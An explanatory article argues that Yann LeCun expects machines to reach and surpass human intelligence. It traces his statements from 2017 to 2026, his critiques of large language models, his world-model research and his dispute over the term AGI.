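# The misconception that Yann LeCun thinks human-level or superhuman AI is impossible

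## What LeCun has said about machines surpassing humans

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI boom. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Yann LeCun*, he joined New York University in 2003 and Meta in 2013, where he was founding director of the research lab FAIR and later chief AI scientist. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he founded.

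LeCun thinks machines will match or surpass human intelligence, and he has said so in public for years. People often describe him as thinking this is impossible because most of his other comments about AI are sceptical, and some are rude. The evidence of what he believes is fairly plain, whether or not his predictions are any good.

### Terms, and five questions

LeCun prefers the term human-level AI for the goal of a machine that matches human abilities across the domains in which humans are capable. He dislikes the more common term for roughly the same goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, surpasses humans in all or nearly all domains. The step from matching humans to surpassing them may be short. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and James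 Manyika of Google, mentions chess and symbolic calculus as things computers already do better than people. A machine that matched people in every other domain would therefore already surpass them in some.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. LeCun wants to build on a world model instead, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. A system with a good world model could predict that a cup will fall if it pushes the cup off a table. He uses the term "objective-driven AI" for a design in which a system plans with a world model to meet set goals while obeying built-in constraints.

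In the argument about AI's dangers, "existential risk" means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A "hard take-off" is a scenario in which AI goes very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability.

With these terms in hand, one can pull apart five questions that the misconception runs together:

1. Can anyone build superhuman AI? LeCun's answer is yes.
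2. By what method? Not by scaling up LLMs. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".
3. When? Not very soon. Today's AI is "not going to take us to human-level AI for quite a while", he said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).
4. Would it be dangerous? He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, reports Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.
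5. What should people call it? Anything that leaves out the word "general".

LeCun's answer on feasibility is yes. His other answers are negative, and a blunt no makes a better headline, but none of them implies that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. Someone can think one approach to building it is hopeless and still expect another to succeed. "Not for quite a while" means he expects it to arrive late. And an argument about how people will stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves only matters if such machines are coming.

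### The record from 2017 to 2024

LeCun was describing human-level AI as a future development well before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In April 2017, when he directed AI research at Facebook, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported his view, given to the Wall Street Journal, that researchers needed decades more to build machines as intelligent as people. He said the field was "quite far from building artificial general intelligence", and further still from superhuman AI. He used the term AGI without objecting to it. The interview is weaker evidence than his later statements, since a person can call something far off without being sure that anyone will achieve it.

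In 2023 LeCun said there was "no question that machines will become smarter than humans". He expected this to happen in "all domains" where people are intelligent, and added, "It's a question of when and how, not a question of if." He treats feasibility as settled, and timing and method as open. These quotes are usually credited to MIT Technology Review, May 2023. The newsletter TuringPost posted them on X under LeCun's name without naming a venue, so the post supports the wording but doesn't confirm where the quotes were published.

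He repeated the point on 13 June 2023 at a Meta press event in Paris. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, wrote in Fortune that LeCun conceded there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. Only the words "no question" are a direct quotation, but Taylor's paraphrase of the rest fits LeCun's quoted remarks from the same event well. He compared worrying about AI safety now to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since turbojets had not been invented then and "human level A.I. has not been invented yet". The comparison relies on the fact that engineers later built turbojets and made them very reliable.

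Kahn (2023), who attended the same event for Fortune, described an image model that Meta released that day, I-JEPA, as the first step in LeCun's roadmap towards safe superhuman intelligence in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. The phrase is Kahn's, but LeCun had set out the roadmap a year earlier, which suggests he thought the goal was achievable. Both headlines quote his dismissal of the danger, and neither mentions that he expects machines to outsmart people.

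CoinGeek, a blockchain news site, summarised LeCun's October 2023 interview with the Financial Times as saying that AI will surpass human intelligence in "most domains", whereas he had said "all" earlier that year. "Most" is CoinGeek's paraphrase, not a quotation, so it is weak evidence that LeCun had weakened his claim. Even if he did say "most", he was still predicting that machines would surpass people in most domains. CoinGeek also reports him saying that once neural networks become as intelligent as human beings, their designers should encode "moral character" into them, to govern them much as laws and morality govern people. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) covered the same interview on 20 October.

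A social media post from the same year is probably his most widely debated statement on the subject. It begins "Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans" and argues that people will remain the "apex species" anyway, because intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. The word "once", rather than "if", implies that he expects this to happen. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes a line that expresses the same expectation more explicitly, in which LeCun had "no doubt" that AI would at some point exceed people "in all the domains that humans can handle (and more)". That line is missing from copies of the post that readers reproduced elsewhere as the full text, so it may come from a companion post or a longer version. It is therefore safer to credit the quotation to The Decoder's report than to the "apex species" post itself.

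On 18 October 2024, LeCun gave a lecture to more than 1,000 people at Columbia University titled "How Could Machines Reach Human-level Intelligence". The subtitle described systems that learn, reason and plan yet stay "steerable and safe". In *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, Columbia's own account of the lecture, Currin (2024) writes that LeCun believes human-level machine intelligence is both possible and desirable. This is also a paraphrase, by a writer for the host institution, but the lecture title is hard to interpret any other way.

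The Columbia lecture also shows how the misunderstanding starts. In the same hour, LeCun said that he hates the term AGI, that existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat, and that next-word prediction is "kind of a hack". He was explaining how he plans to build human-level AI, but a viewer who saw only a thirty-second clip of any of these remarks would think he believes the effort is bound to fail.

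### His clearest recent statement

LeCun's firmest statement that machines will match human intelligence appears in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published in its Winter/Spring 2026 issue. Manyika asked him to explain the difference between AGI and his own preferred phrase, advanced machine intelligence. Before answering, LeCun volunteered that there was "no question" in his mind that one day "machines will be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science". The conversation is a good source to cite because it gives his own words at length and in context, and lists him as an author.

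The rest of the conversation does not suggest that LeCun had changed his mind, although "as intelligent as" is a weaker claim than the "smarter than" of 2023. He discusses AI systems that are better than people at scientific research, and compares working with them to working with colleagues smarter than oneself. He prefers the label artificial superintelligence for advanced AI because it assumes nothing about the nature of human intelligence. He says the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs "before we get to something like AMI or ASI" (advanced machine intelligence or artificial superintelligence). He calls this one of the hardest scientific and technological problems of the age, objects to the idea that a small team working in secret could solve it within a few years, and calls for open research by the whole scientific community.

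At a 2026 summit in India, LeCun rejected the idea that superintelligence would suddenly bring economic abundance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*. He said that who shares in the benefits is "a political question". The word "hype" in the headline could easily mislead, because he was objecting to economic claims about superintelligence.

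### Quotations credited to the wrong place

The "all domains" sentence is sometimes credited to TIME magazine, but it isn't in either of the TIME interviews people tend to have in mind, from September 2023 and February 2024. Both interviews support the same conclusion, but only by implication.

In *Yann LeCun*, a September 2023 TIME interview, LeCun says that bigger LLMs with more training data will not reach human intelligence, and calls them an "off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines. On safety, he says "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet". He says he would make such a system safe by hard-wiring its objectives so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He says he has thought about this for years.

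In the second interview, on 26 January 2024 before an award ceremony in Dubai, LeCun told TIME that human-level intelligence was the mission of FAIR, his lab at Meta. He had just said that LLMs "are not a path towards human-level intelligence", which on its own sounds like a claim that the goal is out of reach. He said systems would first have to learn world models by watching the world, and combine these with planning and perhaps short-term memory. That might open a path to cat-level intelligence, and human-level intelligence would come after simpler forms like that.

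People should also be careful when citing the Wall Street Journal's October 2024 profile of LeCun. Ingram's *Is AI going to save us or kill us?* summarizes its main points: LeCun thinks AI researchers are heading in the wrong direction, that true intelligence will not come from more data and processors, and that AI should learn as a baby does, by forming a model of the world. These points favor a different way of reaching human-level AI and include no forecast of when that might happen.

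Ingram's essay also blurs the point. It describes Hinton's view as the belief that nothing about the human mind is special, so an advanced AI should be able to duplicate and then surpass it, and then reports that LeCun "believes almost the exact opposite". A reader could fairly conclude that LeCun thinks machines will never surpass the mind. In 2023, TIME asked LeCun why he and Hinton differ. He said that Hinton has a higher opinion of how smart LLMs are, is more optimistic about their leading to human-level AI, and fears that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. The two men disagree about how to reach human-level AI and how dangerous it would be, but they agree that machines will get there.

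### Whether he has ever called it impossible

LeCun is not known to have called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He talks and posts so much that he may have said it at some point, but a stray remark would have to outweigh a series of explicit statements to the contrary from 2023 to 2026.

LeCun came nearest to a denial in the same 2026 conversation as his clearest affirmation, when he told Manyika, "There can never be a completely general intelligence." He is ruling out a system that can solve every problem in the world, though the sentence looks like a conclusive denial when quoted alone. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, from which he concludes that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. On this view people are not completely general either, so the limit does not stop a machine from matching or passing them. LeCun says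 he disagrees with "the word general."

His most recent remarks can be read the same way. In November 2026, after a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, declared that superintelligence was on its way. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that LeCun joked that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence. He was denying that a present-day system is superintelligent. He had already used driving as a yardstick in the 2023 Financial Times interview, where he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice and that no car could do the same.

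LeCun's prediction that machines will surpass humans "at some point in the future" sets no date, so it can never be proven wrong. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but his career suggests that he believes it. He ran a laboratory whose mission he described as human-level intelligence, and he left Meta for a company that, according to Brown University, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, the approach he thinks can succeed where LLMs will not.

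## How "LLMs will not get there" becomes "AI will not get there"

LeCun's best-known claim about AI is that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. Many readers equate LLMs with AI, so they easily take this as a claim about the whole field. His own phrasing encourages that reading. In April 2026 he told an audience that "AI sucks", then explained that today's systems handle language well but are helpless in the physical world (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His argument is about what LLMs lack, and he proposes something better.

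### The four missing abilities

LeCun says that intelligent beings can understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason and plan. In March 2024, he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that LLMs either lack these abilities or have them only in "a very primitive way". Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* includes most of this list.

When LeCun talks about understanding the physical world, he means knowledge that people rarely put into words. For example, people can picture a water bottle turned 90 degrees without describing it. Developers can attach a vision system to an LLM, but in 2024 LeCun called the existing attempts "hacks" because the systems had not been trained on video to learn how objects behave.

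Persistent memory means storing things and retrieving them later. On its own, an LLM has only what it learned in training and the text in its context window. LeCun told TIME that humans and animals have a special piece of brain for working memory and that LLMs have no equivalent.

Reasoning, as LeCun uses the word, involves search. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that an intelligent machine needs one component to look for solutions and another to check whether they are any good. A pure LLM does neither. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another and never compares alternatives. It also spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. Developers partly get around this by having models write out their working, so that a harder problem gets more tokens.

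Planning means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. He has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from his chair. Nobody plans the whole journey as a series of muscle movements. LeCun admitted to Fridman that nobody knows how to train an AI system to learn these levels of planning for itself, so his own research has this gap as well as LLMs.

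### The argument that errors compound

LeCun's most mathematical objection concerns how LLMs generate text. They are autoregressive, meaning that they choose each token based on the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

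With *e* = 0.01, the probability that an answer is correct is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. LeCun knew this, and called independence "a very strong assumption" in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that errors are neither independent nor spread evenly. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended much on distant text. The others, such as the end of a stock phrase, become easier to predict as the text grows. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carried a 1% risk of error and the rest carried none, the answer would be right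 82% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured the error rates for both kinds of token together on one benchmark, so their account is a plausible but unestablished alternative to LeCun's formula.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models can correct themselves. Seven models started on mathematics problems, another model planted an error in the first 100 tokens, and the original model carried on. On a set of school-level word problems, the reasoning model R1 got 89% right, against 96% with no planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96% to 43%, and the much smaller Command R7B from 88% to 11%. LeCun's assumption that errors are unrecoverable was therefore nearly right for the small models. But all seven models write one token at a time, so writing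 that way does not by itself make errors unrecoverable. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

The same formula can also support an optimistic conclusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses LeCun's assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, so an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps makes the feasible task ten times longer.

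Developers can also catch errors from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asked an LLM for each step of a 20-disk puzzle repeatedly, chose among the answers by vote, and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests that the important distinction may be whether a model has a checker. A program that verifies proofs, for example, lets a system discard a bad step and try again.

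*LEAD* (2026) gives LeCun some support. It argues that scaling makes individual steps more accurate but does not by itself stop errors from compounding over long tasks, at least when models have no outside tools. Even without tools, the errors clustered on a few hard steps, which does not fit a constant *e*. LeCun identified a real problem for a model that writes straight through without checking, but he was wrong to treat it as a law for everything people build out of LLMs.

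### A four-year-old against the internet

LeCun's other well-known argument is that text contains too little information. He gave the calculation to TIME in January 2024. Developers train a large model on about 10 trillion tokens of roughly 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. That gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 58 times as much as the text, a ratio LeCun rounded to 50.

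The printed interview has "60,000 hours" in the multiplication, shortly after the correct figure of 16,000. The 60,000 is apparently a slip, since it would make the ratio more than 200.

The weakest number is the data rate of the optic nerve. On his Harvard slides, LeCun got 20 megabytes a second by assuming 2 million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bytes a second each. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second per eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. That cuts the ratio from 58 to about 6.

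LeCun has since changed the comparison. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he put both the public text on the internet and a child's visual input at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs", he said. Spread over 16,000 hours, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second, close to the rate his critic had used.

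| Version | Text (bytes) | Child's vision (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2024 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | about 58 |
| Same, with a slower optic nerve | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | about 6 |
| LeCun, July 2026 | about 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ | about 1 |

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because a child staring at a wall takes in a great many of them and learns very little. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. TIME's interviewer objected that text holds the history of human knowledge, while a toddler's eyes mostly deliver basic facts about a three-dimensional world. LeCun replied to TIME that the vast majority of human knowledge never appears in text, and that people pick up much of it before they can speak. His reply assumes that a model cannot learn physical common sense well enough from text. It doesn't rely on the ratio of 50, and counting bytes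 can't show whether the assumption is true.

### What he wants to build instead

LeCun proposes a different kind of machine to solve these problems. He described it in a 2022 position paper, "A path towards autonomous machine intelligence", and has lectured on versions of it since. Its central component is a world model that learns mainly from video and other sensory data.

Learning from video is harder than learning from text. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is finite. Nobody knows a useful way to do this for every possible next video frame. If a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that there will be a wall, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun told Fridman that his lab had spent about ten years trying to make systems predict pixels, and called one long line of that work "a complete failure".

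He now favours a design he calls JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. It converts visual input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, then predicts the representation instead of the pixels. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The system can fail by converting every input into the same representation, which makes prediction easy but useless, so researchers have to design the training to prevent this.

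Objective-driven AI uses such a world model to plan. On the Harvard slides, one module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts what would follow from a series of possible actions. The system scores each predicted outcome on how close it comes to the goal and whether it violates fixed safety constraints, which LeCun calls guardrails. It then searches for the actions with the best score. This system plans before it acts, whereas an LLM chooses its output one token at a time.

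According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. LeCun said at RAISE that Zuckerberg had backed the world-model project, but that Meta's AI organisation shifted its focus in 2025 to catching up on LLMs. He also thought the likely customers for world models were industrial firms, which Meta does not serve. His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Smith (2025) described its aim as building systems that understand physics and maintain persistent memory, two of the four abilities LeCun thinks LLMs lack.

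Someone who thought human-level AI was impossible would have little reason to build this. The company alone doesn't settle the question, because investors could profit from better control systems for power plants and drug factories even if AI never matched humans. The research plan is better evidence. LeCun told his Harvard audience that future AI assistants would need human-level intelligence or more, and he presented his list of missing abilities as things to build.

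### How the headlines changed the claim

LeCun wrote on one slide from that lecture that autoregressive LLMs "can not approach human-level intelligence" and, a few lines further down, that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. Reporting only the first claim makes him seem sceptical about AI as a whole.

The same thing happened to a news story a couple of weeks later. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) covered an event in London under a headline about LLMs never reaching human-level intelligence. The headline was accurate, since LeCun had said that systems trained on language could never get there "unless you change the architecture", and had called LLMs "a distraction, a dead end" on the path to it. The article then described his alternative and ended with his prediction that machines would surpass human intelligence "eventually", though not soon.

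Mind Matters, a website whose publisher champions "human exceptionalism", picked up the story under the headline "Meta AI Scientist: AGI is a Pipe Dream". A line below the headline said that a "soulless algorithm" still can't match human intelligence. The article quoted the "dead end" passage but left out the alternative architecture and the prediction. It then argued that unless AI is a sentient mind, it will at best be a sophisticated computing tool. A reader would naturally assume that LeCun shares this opinion, which is the website's own. The quoted passage is about "an LLM", and only the headline applies its verdict to AGI.

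By October the same site described LeCun's position correctly. Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024), which drew on the Wall Street Journal's profile of him, told readers that he "doesn't say that super-intelligent AI is impossible". The site would have welcomed his support for human exceptionalism, but did not find it when it looked at his views again.

In January 2025 LeCun said at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, that there was "absolutely no way" for today's autoregressive LLMs to get to human intelligence. PYMNTS reported the talk under the headline *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. The article quotes him correctly and notes that "human-level intelligence" is his preferred term for the goal, so in the headline he appears to attack what he was trying to build. The headline also doesn't fit his forecast, in the same talk, that world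 models might bring a breakthrough in robotics within three to five years.

### The case against LLMs in 2026

Some of what LeCun said about LLMs has held up poorly, which is a problem even for a defender who gets all this right.

LeCun told TIME in 2024 that current systems "can't invent new things" and would more or less regurgitate their training data, because developers train them on public data. He allowed that future systems would be different, but that reason applies to later LLMs too. Two months later, on the Harvard slides, he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for.

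In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That is a good reason not to give Claude all the credit, but the claim that LLMs only regurgitate still fails, because nobody's training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

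The proof is also some evidence against the compounding-error argument. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of completing all 17 million lines without one would have been about one in 24 million.

AI has also improved quickly at software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported that public models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. It is hard to see how a system could do a day's worth of programming if, as LeCun told TIME, it could plan only things it had been trained on. His remark at CES that "scaling is saturating" also looks doubtful, unless he meant only the gains from adding more text.

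LeCun has partly changed his view of LLMs. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, more than a month before the Riemann proof, he said that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge "except for" mathematics and software development, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He added that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, whereas he had written in his 2024 slides that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

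LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and software because, as he had explained to Manyika, a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and learn from the results. He also said that models which generate many candidates and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, he can still say that pure LLMs have the limits he described. But the claim becomes much less interesting, because the systems that people call LLMs, and that companies are investing in, include these additions.

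His argument about the physical world has held up better. At RAISE in July 2026 he granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. He pointed out that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Proofs and programming tasks don't test these abilities, so the 2026 results don't settle whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence in all areas.

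The results contradict LeCun's earlier claims that LLMs are bad at mathematics, that they can't produce anything new, and that compounding errors prevent them from doing long tasks correctly without a major redesign. They don't change what he believes about AI as a whole. If LLMs reach human level, he will have been wrong about how to build the human-level AI he has predicted for years.

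## How his objection to the term AGI is heard as denial

LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI, but he also says machines will one day outdo people in every domain where people are capable. These statements are consistent because the first is about the word "general", which he thinks misdescribes human intelligence and so would also misdescribe a machine that matches it.

In January 2024, a TIME interviewer reminded LeCun that Mark Zuckerberg had just made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a central goal of Meta. LeCun answered that the mission of his lab, FAIR, was human-level intelligence, and that he didn't like to call it AGI "because human intelligence is not general at all". He admitted he had lost the argument over the name. Later in the interview he used the term himself, saying that "AGI, or human-level AI" was not just around the corner.

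### Why he thinks people are specialised

LeCun used the term AGI without complaint in 2017. By 2019 he had an argument against it, which he explained to Lex Fridman in a podcast clip titled *Benchmarks for Human-Level Intelligence*.

LeCun asked Fridman to imagine that someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles its million or so fibres, always in the same way. All the information still reaches the brain, but two points that are neighbours in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex. LeCun said the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours. Human vision works because it is wired to treat nearby points as related, and he counts that as specialisation.

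He then turned to counting. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to say whether a certain pattern is present. A rule that gives a yes or no for every possible input is called a Boolean function. With two fibres there are four possible inputs and 2⁴, or 16, such rules. With *n* fibres there are 2ⁿ inputs and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ rules. For a million fibres, that exponent is itself a number with 301,030 digits. (In the clip LeCun gave 2 to the power of a million as the number of rules, which is really the number of inputs. The correct figure helps his case.)

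A brain can implement only a tiny fraction of these rules. If 10¹⁶ bits were enough to describe every connection in a brain, there could be at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ differently wired brains, and that exponent has only 17 digits. LeCun concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized".

LeCun says people don't notice that their intelligence isn't general because they can't conceive of the problems they are unable to grasp. He compared this to measuring the pressure and temperature of a gas. Those few numbers leave out almost everything about how the individual molecules are moving, and physicists call the rest entropy. There could be structure in those movements that human minds are not built to perceive. Currin reports that at Columbia in 2024, LeCun put the point as a tautology, saying that the problems we can imagine are the problems we can imagine. This explains why people would feel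 that their intelligence was general even if it weren't, but it is not evidence that human intelligence is specialized.

The counting argument is correct but proves less than it seems to. Almost all of those rules are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want a brain or a computer to learn. Even the largest data centre could compute only a tiny fraction of them, so the argument gives no reason to think that machines will fall short of people. The shuffled-nerve example is better evidence for specialisation, because seeing is a task that people care about.

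### The exchange with Demis Hassabis

LeCun repeated the argument more bluntly in *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December. He said that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. He gave the example of chess, saying that "we suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

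Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts the "no free lunch" point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has that kind of generality, and Hassabis says that human brains and today's large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. He also finds it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

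LeCun and three colleagues make his case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). They deny that people are general in either sense. They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they doubt is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess", and answer that he clearly isn't compared with the best programs.

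LeCun judges human intelligence by how well people do a task compared with what is possible, while Hassabis judges it by how many kinds of task people can take up at all. In chess, people do badly by LeCun's measure because a laptop can beat them, but they do well by Hassabis's because they were able to invent the game and learn it.

LeCun and Hassabis are also closer in their views than the tone of their exchange suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the idea that human intelligence is general because people can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. They say this comes closer to the kind of intelligence they favour, and they object mainly to calling it general. They also write that much of the wider disagreement about AI "stems less from evidence than from terminology". Hassabis had already granted that finite systems specialise, and neither man was arguing that machines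 can't match people.

### The names he prefers

When Fridman suggested in 2019 that the field could drop the word "general", LeCun offered "human level" instead. He later adopted "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk he gave in Paris in February 2025, in which he said that Meta used this name and pronounced it like *ami*, the French for "friend". He used it for systems that are safe by design and have the four abilities he thinks LLMs lack, so it is effectively a name for his own research programme.

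LeCun has since named his company, AMI Labs, after his preferred term, "advanced machine intelligence". *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, also opposes using the term AGI and says the company doesn't chase labels, which is slightly odd given its name. The article suggests that this stance may also be good positioning, since it makes the company look more scientific than its rivals. An unnamed researcher quoted in the article gives a better reason for avoiding the term: everyone who hears "AGI" pictures something different. According to the researcher, some people think of human-level test scores, venture capitalists think of whatever would get one of their companies valued at $10 billion, and others think of consciousness.

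The newest name is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which Goldfeder and colleagues propose as the field's goal. They define it as intelligence that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They think the most likely way to reach it is through world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of raw data without human labels, but the definition doesn't require either.

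The definition of SAI also has problems, starting with the word "useful", which the paper leaves undefined. The paper faults OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing whether a system could learn "any task humans can do" would take a long list too. It also warns against relying too heavily on "human-level" measures, which is awkward because LeCun has preferred the term "human-level AI" for years.

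Still, the paper helps show what he rejects. It goes through seven published definitions of AGI and gives one main fault for each. It calls four of them "not consistent", meaning that they describe something that isn't truly general. One of these is Hassabis's own definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper objects that this covers only what humans do and leaves out physical tasks such as walking, but it doesn't say that such a system would be impossible to build.

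LeCun and his co-authors do call two of the definitions infeasible. One requires performance in every computable environment, which almost nobody means by AGI. The other, by Morris and colleagues, requires a system to perform a wide range of tasks at or above human level, which is close to the ordinary meaning of the term. A reader could fairly cite this as LeCun endorsing the claim that AGI, in one common sense, is unachievable. But they call that definition infeasible because it stresses performing all the tasks directly, which they think would take unlimited resources, over learning them as needed. Their alternative would surpass people at any human task it set out to learn.

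The dispute is therefore about design as well as terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to beat a single system that does everything, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. If AGI means one mind that is best at everything at once, LeCun and his co-authors neither expect nor want it. Superhuman ability is still the aim of both designs.

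### How readers turn it into a denial

In July 2026 LeCun posted that "The G in AGI is nonsense". The news aggregator Digg reported in a headline that he called AGI nonsense, which extended his objection from the word "general" to the whole idea.

A Fast Company article about the December 2025 podcast changed LeCun's meaning more subtly. He had said, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," referring to an illusion people have about themselves. One version of the headline, which survives in Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?*, followed that question with "Yann LeCun thinks so", which made the machine the illusion.

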